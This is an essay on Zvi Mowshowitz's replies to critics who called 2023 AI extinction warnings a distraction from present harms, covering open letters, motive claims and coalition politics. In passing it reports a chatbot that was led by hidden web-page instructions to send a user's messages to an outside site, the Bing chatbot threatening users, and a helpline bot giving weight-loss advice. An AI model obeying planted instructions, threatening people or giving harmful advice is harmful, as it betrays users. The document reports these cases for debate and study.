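# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to the charge that AI extinction risk is a distraction

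## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the accusation that they distract

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has covered artificial intelligence weekly since early 2023. That spring, hundreds of researchers and executives publicly warned that AI might one day kill everyone. Other researchers replied that such warnings were a distraction. They study present harms, meaning the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, lost privacy, exploited labour and misinformation. Mowshowitz shared the fear of extinction and answered the accusation in his newsletter. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI kills all humans. Existential risk, or x-risk, also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its future.

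Mowshowitz makes his case on distraction in short, quickly written remarks, many of them sarcastic, scattered across his newsletter. He publishes about five posts a week, one of them a long AI roundup. The roundup starts with "mundane utility", the practical use people get from language models, and moves on to "mundane harms", his name for AI harms that fall short of catastrophe. Later sections cover catastrophic and existential risk and the public argument about them. Under each heading he quotes other people's posts, often from Twitter, and adds a line or a paragraph of his own. *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicler. He trims the posts he quotes, usually without marking the cuts, and tells readers to check the original where it matters, so the critics' own writing is a better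 guide to what they believed.

### Two communities and two open letters

AI ethics is the research and advocacy community centred on fairness, accountability and present harms. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) names Meredith Broussard, Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil among the community's voices. The essay's examples of such harms include policing that falls disproportionately on people of colour, hiring systems that mark down résumés with feminine signals, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. The AI safety community centres on loss of control and extinction risk. It worries mainly about future systems so capable that their makers could not correct or stop them.

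The dispute began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilization. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from the AI ethics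 side, alongside Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the extinction-risk side.

The second document came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its single sentence calls for making it a "global priority" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, alongside other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. It proposes no policy. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed, as did the people who wrote the standard AI textbook and professors who study pandemics,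 climate and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta signed. Mowshowitz did, though the published list omitted his name.

The CAIS statement, the single sentence that people signed, covers extinction risk but not present harms. In a press release the same day, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for grappling with misinformation, malicious use and disempowerment while also confronting the threat to human existence.

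### The critics' case

Some of the first people to object to the pause letter were researchers whose work it cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, published a formal reply on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The paper's title likens a language model to a parrot, producing fluent text without understanding it. Gebru and Mitchell had both lost jobs working on AI ethics at Google.

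The four agreed with parts of the letter, and had already proposed provenance and watermarking systems to help people tell synthetic media from real. But in a passage reprinted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals and steered the discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds". They tied this to longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, which they saw behind the institute. In the summary that heads *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after her time at Google, they say that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They therefore wanted regulators to target opacity, unaccountable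 companies and exploitative labour practices. Their objection concerns responsibility as much as timing, because focusing on a mind that might escape its makers can make those makers look like fellow victims.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the most detailed case against the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed that three of the letter's subjects, misinformation, labour and safety, were among the main risks of AI. But they objected that in each case the signatories had chosen a speculative version of the risk and ignored the harm already being done.

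On misinformation, the letter raised the prospect of machines producing a flood of propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the hard part of disinformation had always been distributing it. They already saw harm from people trusting fluent text that was wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On labour, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without credit or payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT, rather than to the end of all jobs. On safety, they focused on chatbots that leak confidential details when a user words a request cleverly, rather than on the loss of civilization. An assistant with access to someone's email and files could do far worse without any leap in capability.

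A pause on new models does nothing about models already in use, so Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product safety and consumer protection law, which can treat a medical tool differently from a search engine. They also thought the letter would backfire. In their view, it advertised the models by exaggerating what they could do, and it gave companies a reason to keep them closed to outside researchers by treating them as something to contain. The charge of exaggeration concerned the models of March 2023, and the argument about remedies doesn't depend on it.

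In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz answered the short versions of these two replies that Bender and Narayanan had posted on Twitter. Like them, he disliked the letter's mixture of near-term and long-term risks, but for the opposite reason. They thought the letter had turned real problems into science fiction, while he thought that mentioning job losses and propaganda made a warning about human survival less clear, though he called both kinds of worry serious. He described the mention of near-term risks as a "peace offering" that few of the people who cared about those risks would accept, and gave Bender and Narayanan as examples. He answered Narayanan mostly with mockery, listing the four harms Narayanan had named and joking that the letter's real offence was having the wrong "affectations". He did not discuss whether the letter had picked the wrong version of each problem.

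The CAIS statement drew a more philosophical reply on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that a "global priority" must be urgent as well as important, and they doubt that rogue AI qualifies. They argue that a person using AI negligently or maliciously could do whatever a rogue system might do, and much sooner. By contrast, a pandemic was still under way in May 2023, and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They add that if the signatories believe current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If the signatories instead think runaway AI awaits some scientific advance that nobody can anticipate, then harms that people can reduce today should come first.

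The second half of that dilemma is weaker than it looks. A danger that is years away can still need work now if preparing for it takes years. Hendrycks made much the same point in the press release, arguing that it was not too early to build guardrails. Lazar and his co-authors have a partial answer. They ask why anyone would trust society to manage future systems if it will not do the hard work of managing present ones, and they want institutions that reduce existing risks and are ready for new ones. They would keep extreme risks in the conversation as long as those risks did not dominate it, and would also ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built at all.

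Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argued that the fear of superintelligence hides the power of a handful of corporations to decide which AI systems get built, what the systems do and whom they serve. She had helped organize Google workers against a Pentagon drone contract and says the company then forced her out; Google says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she was responding to Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI and had said on television that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker objected that the harms happening now fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and that for them these harms are existential. She compared the fear of superintelligence to children's ghost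 stories, which become hard to disbelieve once everyone is frightened.

Whittaker continued to make this criticism over the following weeks. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, reported on a keynote she gave in Berlin in early June and classed her position as one of at least three extremes. In a Slate interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that existential arguments implicitly ask everyone to wait until the most privileged people are in danger before considering a risk big enough to care about.

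By the end of June the accusation had reached *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, which ran an editorial whose title urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) dispute the editorial and quote its closing lines, which call existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and ask for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Huw Price, a philosopher, had a stake in the question because he co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. But much of the editorial's argument does depend on the wording he picked out, since calling present risks the "actual" ones assumes that extinction is not among them.

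### Three claims in one word

The charge that extinction risk is a distraction can refer to three claims, and a critic can hold any one of them without the others. The first is that devoting attention, money or political effort to extinction risk takes them away from present harms. The second is that companies or their allies promote extinction risk to avoid regulation or to advertise their products. The third is that extinction from AI is too speculative or too remote to be a priority.

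Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* that science-fiction worries have "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. Whittaker and *Nature*'s editors say similar things. Figures on funding, news coverage or legislation could test this crowding-out claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor gave none.

The motive claim has weaker and stronger versions. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the pause letter set out a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind it, whose major donors include Musk's foundation. But people can benefit from a warning they sincerely believe. Lazar and his co-authors make a similarly limited claim. They distrust executives who want to profit from AI and also be trusted to protect the public from it, but they don't accuse them of lying. Narayanan went further in a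 tweet that Techdirt quotes, saying that long-term concerns had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". Whittaker went about as far in June, when she described a ghost story being used to hijack attention in the debate over regulation. She also told Context that the technology industry had too much influence over that debate. The law professor Ryan Calo made another version of the claim, which Mowshowitz answered directly.

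Lazar and his co-authors argue carefully that extinction is too speculative, basing the claim on timing and the need for an advance nobody can foresee. Whittaker is blunter. She sees no evidence that large models have any spark of consciousness, and notes that people can still unplug the servers. Her first point doesn't address most arguments for extinction risk, which depend on what a system can do, not on whether it is conscious. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* goes further and calls the potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". Narayanan, by contrast, called the long-term concerns "valid" in his tweet about strategic deployment, so his complaint there was about how people used the fear, not about its basis.

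Refuting one claim does not refute the others. Even if every signatory of the CAIS statement was sincere, reporters and legislators could have turned their attention from biased hiring software to rogue superintelligence, and the crowding-out claim would be true with nobody to blame. Executives who signed for commercial advantage could still be right about the risk. Even if work on present harms had lost neither money nor attention, extinction might be too unlikely to deserve the effort it gets. And a high estimate of the risk might justify diverting money or attention from that work, but it would not show that none had been diverted.

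One of Whittaker's complaints fits none of the three, and neither estimates of extinction risk nor counts of research grants are relevant to it. She said that Hinton had shown no solidarity when Gebru, Mitchell and others risked their careers to raise concerns inside Google, and that the public listened to him after ignoring women, especially Black women, who had spoken earlier and more concretely.

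## Mowshowitz's reply to the claim that the warnings serve the companies

On 1 June 2023, two days after the CAIS statement, Mowshowitz went through the reactions to it in his weekly roundup. Much of the hostility came from people who claimed the warnings served the companies. One poster called the statement a marketing strategy. Another, using the name Beff Jezos, wrote that people like Hassabis and Musk owned large parts of the AI industry and would gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Mowshowitz called that "blatantly untrue" and moved on. Ryan Calo offered a more substantial argument than either poster.

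### Calo's two reasons

Calo gave two reasons why people who build AI would raise the alarm about it. First, dealing with what AI does to labour, privacy or the environment is expensive for a company, whereas guarding against an AI that somehow "wakes up" would hardly change its business, so the company benefits if the public worries about that instead. Second, the warning brings prestige, since a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. Calo thought the developers wanted people to believe they had split the atom again, when their systems were using human training data to guess words, pixels or sounds. He wrote that if AI did threaten humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, degrading information and exploiting natural resources. He granted that many of those giving the warning sincerely believed it, but asked readers to consider how plausible the belief was.

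Mowshowitz finds it "amusing" that Calo credits people with good faith while accusing them of what Mowshowitz calls a conspiracy to favour their businesses. He is also amused that Calo thinks protection against extinction would change those businesses little. He says he would love it if that protection cost roughly nothing, because then people might actually provide it.

For the other replies, Mowshowitz mostly quoted people with approval. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, mocked the idea that it is clever marketing to suggest your product could destroy civilization. The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar joke, as did Mowshowitz, who said the signatories were so crafty they hadn't even mentioned regulation. Haydn Belfield, who researched existential risk at Cambridge, counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories and said they had no business model to protect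 and no reason to hype a company's products.

The joke's reasoning was weak even in 2023. Under Silver's post, a commenter, David Marcus, asked whether such a powerful technology wouldn't require enormous investment to "win the race". That is a fair description of how AI companies raise money. Mowshowitz quoted the objection and replied only that this sort of thing would not stop until people wised up.

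Events in 2026 helped the commenter's case. Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release a model called Claude Mythos Preview because it could carry out cyberattacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that this was a public relations play and that it had worked, with reporters breathlessly repeating the company's talking points. Gary Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the warnings and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. When news reports said that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development, Karl Bode described the coverage in *Selling You The End Of The World* as "a lot of free marketing".

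The Mythos episode differs somewhat from what Silver was laughing at. Customers will pay for a model that finds security flaws in software, so a warning about that skill also advertises the model. A warning that the product may kill its buyers is harder to see as advertising. Gary Marcus also gives only the order of events, which doesn't show that the warnings raised the valuation. Still, a company can plainly gain from calling its product dangerous, and Silver's joke assumes that it can't.

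Mowshowitz has a stronger argument about cost. In the same roundup, he defended Hinton's suggestion that developers put as much effort into keeping AI under control as into improving it, and said he strongly opposed training and releasing another generation of models. Following Hinton's suggestion or forgoing new models would cost a company a great deal of money. But Calo was describing what the companies faced in practice, and signing a sentence that proposes no policy costs them nothing. Mowshowitz's reply would defeat Calo's first reason only if the companies had agreed to bear some of that expense.

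The Center for AI Safety followed its statement with proposals, which Mowshowitz reported a week later in *AI #15* (2023). The center asked for legal liability for harms caused by AI, for regulators to scrutinize how companies build their models as well as how people use them, and for human oversight of automated systems. The first two proposals drew on a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group that Meredith Whittaker co-founded. Mowshowitz complained that the list did too little about extinction and aimed mostly at lesser harms. An organization trying to distract the public from those harms would be unlikely to publish such a list. However, the executives had signed only the one-sentence statement, not the proposals.

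Calo's concession of good faith doesn't contradict his theory, because a company can give its most worried employees a platform when that is convenient. Calo also doesn't use the word "conspiracy" in the post as Mowshowitz reproduces it. He does write that the developers "want you to think" something, and this claim about intent is slightly in tension with his concession, but he conceded good faith only to "many" of them.

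Belfield's count shows that people with nothing to sell reached the same conclusion as the executives, so the belief can be explained without a commercial motive. "No incentive" is too strong, though, since a professor can consult for a laboratory or hold shares in one. And however many professors signed, their reasons don't explain why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did.

Christopher Manning, of Stanford's AI laboratory, accused the whole AI safety community of building hype about existential risk to distract from real harms "while developing AI at full speed". He was nearly as critical of the AI ethics community, which he said had built a brand on finding faults everywhere and telling people not to use AI. He thought most people in the field worked quietly between these two groups and expected careful engineering and regulation to contain the risks, as they had with electricity, cars and planes.

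Mowshowitz used Manning's post to illustrate a grievance that people who raise an alarm early get no credit when others come to agree. He quoted Sherjil Ozair of DeepMind, who found it funny that people were scrambling for the respectable centre while ridiculing those who had made room for it. Neither Mowshowitz nor Ozair addressed the charge of distraction. They could have replied that Manning had conflated two groups. The heads of the laboratories were warning about AI while building it as fast as they could, but Mowshowitz wanted them to stop building it. In the same roundup, he blamed OpenAI for "reckless deployments" and for setting off a race.

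### The bar for alleging bad faith

In *AI #15*, published on 8 June and subtitled "The Principle of Charity", Mowshowitz discussed a post by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. She had written that most people who are mainly concerned about extinction risk, and most who are mainly concerned about bias, are sincere and well-meaning, and that only those open to this can have a fruitful discussion. Some readers took her to mean that nobody should ever accuse an individual of bad faith. Mowshowitz did not agree with that rule. He wrote that at some point you have to conclude that a particular person is not arguing in good faith and move on, but that this is very different from saying it about a large share of the people whose concerns differ from yours. He called this "a very high bar" and thought that his newsletters had met it exactly once, in a case he didn't name.

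Mowshowitz also defended the sincerity of people who worry about extinction. Bengio had observed that most of them would love to be convinced they are wrong. Mowshowitz agreed, saying that only an actual solution would make him happier. Janus, a pseudonymous AI researcher, said that the roughly 300 people then working on extinction risk would all rather be doing something else, such as making big money in technology or finance. This testimony is plausible, though it comes from people on the same side. It doesn't show that the companies' executives are sincere, because they were already making big money in technology.

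Elsewhere in the roundup Mowshowitz did discuss people at the laboratories. The researcher Daniel Eth had listed reasons why someone might believe AI could kill everyone and keep building it anyway. For example, they might think that the technology is inevitable and they would handle it better than a rival, or that their own part of the work is harmless. Mowshowitz added more reasons, starting with "I wanted the money". So within a week of laughing at Calo, he was describing much the same combination of sincere belief in the danger and a financial motive. But he thought money might explain why these people kept building, whereas Calo thought it might explain why they gave the warning.

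*AI #15* also cites Paul Crowley, a poster who applied the word "Bulverism" to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had just published an essay dismissing fears about AI. C. S. Lewis coined the word for the habit of answering an argument by speculating about why someone makes it. It would fit the AI ethics researchers badly, because Narayanan and Kapoor had gone through the harms in the pause letter one by one, and even Calo gave a reason for thinking extinction far-fetched.

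Mowshowitz came close to Bulverism himself in the same issue, though he was kinder than Calo about his opponents' motives. In the introduction, he said he had written detailed answers to two posts by people he respected, then deleted them because he decided that answering the arguments missed the point. He promised instead to explain the following week what was making these people argue so badly. The two were apparently Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called the CAIS statement a mistake, since Mowshowitz says of each that he has a theory about what is going on and sympathizes with the motives.

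### What sincerity leaves open

A company can benefit from which risks get discussed even if its executives are sincere and nobody planned it. Reporters treat the head of a laboratory as an authority on the danger, legislators ask for help writing the rules, and rules for future systems don't restrict today's products. Calo's first reason could therefore still be right as a claim about how companies benefit rather than what executives intend. Testing it would require evidence about what companies lobbied for and which laws they escaped.

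Mowshowitz accepted the general case against regulation but thought AI was an exception. On 1 June he sarcastically welcomed opponents of AI regulation to the group of people who understand that regulation mainly serves insiders. In *AI #15* he passed on the AI researcher David Krueger's worry that the effort to regulate AI might end in pure regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, because nobody yet knew what effective rules would look like. Mowshowitz replied that people had better work it out quickly.

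Krueger has since made a historical argument to Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He allowed that companies may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but said that the fear of extinction began decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies therefore didn't invent it, though they could have adopted it because it suited them. But the chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down. This is evidence against an industry-wide strategy, but weaker evidence against one pursued by younger laboratories that need to impress investors.

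Calo seems to have seen that a motive alone would not make the risk small, because he ended his post by asking how plausible the belief was. His post depends mostly on that question. If AI systems will never do more than guess words, the warnings are wrong whoever gives them. Mowshowitz did not address the question in his reply to Calo, although he had published four essays on the probability of catastrophe the day before.

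### The charge from the White House

By October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to a speech published by Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was deeply afraid. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Vice President JD Vance had similarly suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Sacks thought companies talked about extinction to obtain costly rules, which is nearly the reverse of Calo's theory that they did it to escape them.

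Mowshowitz replied in *AI #138 Part 2* (2025), this time comparing the alleged strategy with the company's conduct. Anthropic, he wrote, had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills. It had demanded that SB 1047, California's best-known AI safety bill, be weakened, and even then had not endorsed it. The only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright was SB 53, a modest transparency law that Sacks himself had praised the week before as a possible national framework. He acknowledged that Anthropic had lobbied against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, a moratorium that he had opposed too. He also quoted a post by someone at OpenAI, a direct competitor, who thought it "obvious" that Anthropic's people were sincere. This reply is much better than the one he gave Calo, though it wouldn't have answered Calo's questions about labour, privacy and the environment.

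But he also accused Sacks of lying. He wrote that Sacks must have known the claims were false and was following a deliberate strategy to make a bipartisan issue partisan and keep AI companies free of any rules. He extended the charge to the venture capital firm a16z and other technology investors, who he said were "fearmongering and lying" to push their agenda. He had made one such accusation by June 2023, but this one covered a good part of an industry. Sacks was well placed to know the facts, but Mowshowitz was still inferring dishonesty from a false statement and an interest in making it, and people who call Anthropic's warnings a marketing ploy reason in the same way.

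The question came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and saying Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, had also confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. It would be odd for employees to promote their company by announcing that it has no plan for its most dangerous product. But a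 friend of Gary Marcus had already argued, in a remark that Marcus quotes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, that outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and that this is a reason to want government oversight.

In his roundup that week, Mowshowitz complained that many people who weren't worried had accepted the story that the warnings were all marketing, which the media and advocates of faster AI development had spread. He quoted the journalist Charlie Warzel, a self-described sceptic of the companies, who wrote that sceptics would come closer to the accountability they want by taking loss of control seriously than by dismissing it as fantasy. Mowshowitz was also less willing than in 2023 to treat a company's warnings as evidence of its intentions. OpenAI's chief scientist had just published an essay saying that AI's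 capabilities were growing faster than researchers were learning to control it. Mowshowitz admired the essay but called it completely at odds with the company's lobbying. He wrote that if the lobbying changed to match the essay, that would be a sign that OpenAI as a company meant it.

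## Mowshowitz's case for working on both kinds of harm, and its limits

If work on extinction risk competes with work on present harms, the critics would have reason to object even if everyone who warned of extinction was sincere. In his roundup of 1 June 2023, Mowshowitz argued that preventing extinction requires dealing with present harms as well. He took the idea from Andrew Critch, an early signatory of the pause letter who had worked on existential risk for about twelve years.

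### The fabric of society

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch wrote that fairness, protection against bias, and employment were crucial to preventing extinction and that nobody should treat them as distractions from it. He said they hold together the "fabric of society", which people need to work as a team on anything important. He partly blamed his own side for the quarrel, because its members used "near termist" as a put-down. He also disliked the division between near-term and long-term risks, because he expected AI to match human abilities within ten years and so considered extinction a short-term risk.

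The connection is especially close in Critch's forecast. He gave about a 50% chance to a future in which each AI system obeys its makers, but competition gradually takes the world economy out of human control, and people die from some mix of pollution, exhausted resources and war. They would survive only by cooperating better. Mowshowitz thought Critch was too optimistic about getting AI to obey anyone. If an AI system escapes control, a healthy society may not help much by then, so in Mowshowitz's version society matters earlier, while people are still deciding whether to build the system.

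Mowshowitz argues that avoiding extinction requires sane collective decisions, and that a society that is breaking down is worse at making them. People who fear extinction therefore need to stop AI from destabilizing society, and should generally try to make the present world a good one. He adds that people will care about humanity's future only if they have something to look forward to in their own, such as a decent life and a family. Without that, helping to build more powerful AI might look like their least bad option. He concludes that those worried about extinction must guard against mass unemployment and widespread deepfakes. He also wants more houses where people want to live, reform of permitting and of shipping between ports, and a society in which everyone who wants children can have them.

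Critch had asked both sides for more empathy. Mowshowitz agreed that people should be nicer, but said that in his experience those who didn't care about extinction were much worse about dismissing the other side's concerns. He wrote that they "constantly warn of the distraction of x-risk" or call it a smokescreen, when they could ask to add their own priorities. He thought his side should keep trying anyway. His complaint fits Whittaker and *Nature*'s editors better than Lazar and his co-authors, who wanted to keep extreme risks in the conversation.

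Mowshowitz gives no evidence that a damaged society is worse at preventing extinction, and an example in the same roundup suggests that some damage might help. Earlier in 2023, Microsoft had released a Bing search chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened its users. The writer Wei Dai pointed out that irresponsible releases are useful for getting the public worried about AI. Mowshowitz agreed, and said Microsoft had done "a great service" by showing AI going haywire. Anyone who wanted to prevent present harms only to lower extinction risk would therefore have to welcome a few of them. His argument works better for slow, demoralizing harms like unemployment than for frightening incidents that make people pay attention.

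His list also leaves out fairness and bias, which Critch put first. The omission may be an accident in a quickly written paragraph, and he ended it with "Everything counts", which leaves room for them. But his argument is weaker for harms that fall on a minority. Police software that wrongly singles out Black people can ruin lives without making a whole country much less able to regulate AI, and this is the kind of harm Whittaker was complaining about. Critch's version applies better here, because people whom society treats unfairly have less reason to join its team. Mowshowitz could say something similar about people with no future to look forward to. Even then, the main reason to help them would be that doing so helps everyone else survive.

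He could reply that he was addressing readers who already cared most about extinction and needed a reason of this sort. He also didn't think present harms mattered only as a means. In *AI #15* he shared a demonstration by Sayash Kapoor, who had critiqued the pause letter with Narayanan. In it, ChatGPT visited a web page containing hidden instructions, then sent each of the user's later messages to that site. Mowshowitz called such attacks an unsolved problem that would get far worse unless people did something about it. Such attacks were one of the four harms he had mocked Narayanan for listing in March.

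But he tolerated some harms that AI ethics researchers would not. An American charity for people with eating disorders had planned to replace its hotline staff with a chatbot, then withdrew the bot after it gave a user advice on losing weight. Mowshowitz thought the criticism mostly fair, but a week later he wrote that if such embarrassing failures never happened, people would be adopting AI too slowly. He was weighing the failure against the technology's benefits, whereas the AI ethics community would more likely ask who was responsible for it.

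### Different approaches to different harms

Two months before he endorsed Critch's point, Mowshowitz objected that the pause letter mixed the two kinds of harm, which he said needed "very different approaches". He worried most about the letter's standard of proof. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Mowshowitz thought this came close to a ban, because no technology that changes a whole society could pass that test in advance. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a thorough risk assessment before releasing it.

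Mowshowitz was willing to let society adapt to AI's effects on jobs and propaganda as they arose. When the economist Adam Ozimek criticized the letter, Mowshowitz agreed that a pause meant mostly to protect jobs would be "quite a terrible proposal".

The distinction makes sense because a government can ban a bad hiring tool after it appears but can't reverse an extinction. But adapting afterwards works only if somebody has a reason to fix the problem. Mowshowitz suggested that companies already had reasonable incentives to deal with attacks on people's email. Companies have much less incentive to fix a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants, because the applicants aren't the customers.

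He understood why the signatories had merged the two worries. He thought a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for either danger. According to notes from his podcast interview *Should we halt progress in AI?*, the mixture must have been a deliberate way to attract signatures. His overall verdict in March 2023 was favourable. He expected a six-month pause to have little direct effect on progress, since companies could keep improving the models they had, but he thought it would give the few frontier laboratories some practice in coordinating.

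### What a coalition is for

The reaction to the pause letter had revealed what *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned with AI's existing effects and those concerned with its possible future risks. The CAIS statement made some people worry that the conflict was getting worse. Yo Shavit, an AI researcher, complained that people worried about extinction were gloating over their press coverage and angering potential allies. Shavit said many sceptics already supported legal liability, model auditing and certification, mandatory reporting of the largest training runs, and funding for safety research, and urged the gloaters to settle for most of what they wanted.

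Mowshowitz replied in *AI #15* that he favoured those measures and taking what was on offer, but he asked whether this amounted to three quarters of a loaf or "almost nothing" in helping people stay alive. He would listen to arguments that a modest law prepared the way for a stronger one or made death slightly less likely, but he had no patience with being told only that he was unrealistic.

Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher, had earlier written with Carina Prunkl about bridging near-term and long-term concerns. She was pleased that extreme risks were getting attention but disheartened by the growing tension. She thought people concerned about any harm from AI could already campaign together for stronger oversight of the companies, and that such coalitions were the best chance of preventing harm now and later. Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic. He wrote that if you mostly care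 about one goal, joining a coalition for another matters mainly for whether it helps you reach yours, and can be "either very good or very bad strategy".

He sounded more generous when he answered the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that less than a fifth of the effort behind AI regulation would address extinction or AI taking most jobs. Hanson expected most of his own followers to withhold their support for that reason. Mowshowitz said this was the wrong way to think about it, because he cared about what a proposal would do and would not reject a helpful one just because most of it dealt with something else. He also said he could imagine rules worse than having none, and that he saw his role as improving proposals more than voting yes or no on them.

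These two answers imply different tests. A law that reduced bias and did nothing about extinction could pass the test he gave Hanson, because it would be a net improvement, but it would mostly fail the one he gave Whittlestone. The answers are compatible if he would support such a law but not spend much effort on getting it passed, though he doesn't say so. Elsewhere in the same issue, he thought a proposed government facility for testing AI, a measure he considered minor, was better than nothing provided it didn't "crowd out too much other action". The critics have the same concern about work on extinction risk.

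Daniel Eth thought each side could gain from the other's policies. Eth was surprised that so few people said they doubted the extinction risk but liked audits and licensing and hoped to work together. Eth suggested that people worried about other harms would get more of what they wanted by answering "yes, and" instead of "no, but". Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint the week before, but Eth presented it as practical advice. Mowshowitz's own answer to Whittlestone was closer to "yes, but".

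A coalition partner might reasonably object that Mowshowitz's support depends on his own estimate of extinction risk. If he decided that a joint campaign was no longer helping to prevent extinction, he would have a reason to leave it, however much bias or exploitation remained. He had written on 1 June that efforts to reduce the risk would be worthwhile even at the low end of the plausible range. That might persuade a sceptic to join his campaign, but the sceptic would still have little assurance that Mowshowitz would keep supporting theirs. Advocates for fair hiring could also leave once they had their law.

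### Three proposals for two kinds of harm

The Center for AI Safety also tried "yes, and", but started from present harms. After its statement, it published *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, which proposed legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and human oversight. The center presented these as measures that other people had designed for present harms and that would also make future systems safer. It said that safety researchers and those who study fairness, accountability and ethics want many of the same rules, and it promised to release separate recommendations on future systems soon.

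The first two measures came from a brief that the AI Now Institute had published to oppose exempting general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses such as language models, from the European Union's AI Act. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the reply to the pause letter, helped lead the work on the brief. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) dates it to 14 April, more than six weeks before the CAIS statement. The center was therefore borrowing from a critic who had dismissed talk of powerful digital minds as hype.

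AI Now wanted to stop the original developers of AI models from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the businesses that build on them. The Center for AI Safety argued that better liability law could give people redress for misinformation and biased algorithms, and would also push companies to make safety a priority from the start. That push is weaker for extinction than for accidents that leave survivors, because nobody would be left to sue, but it might still build careful habits.

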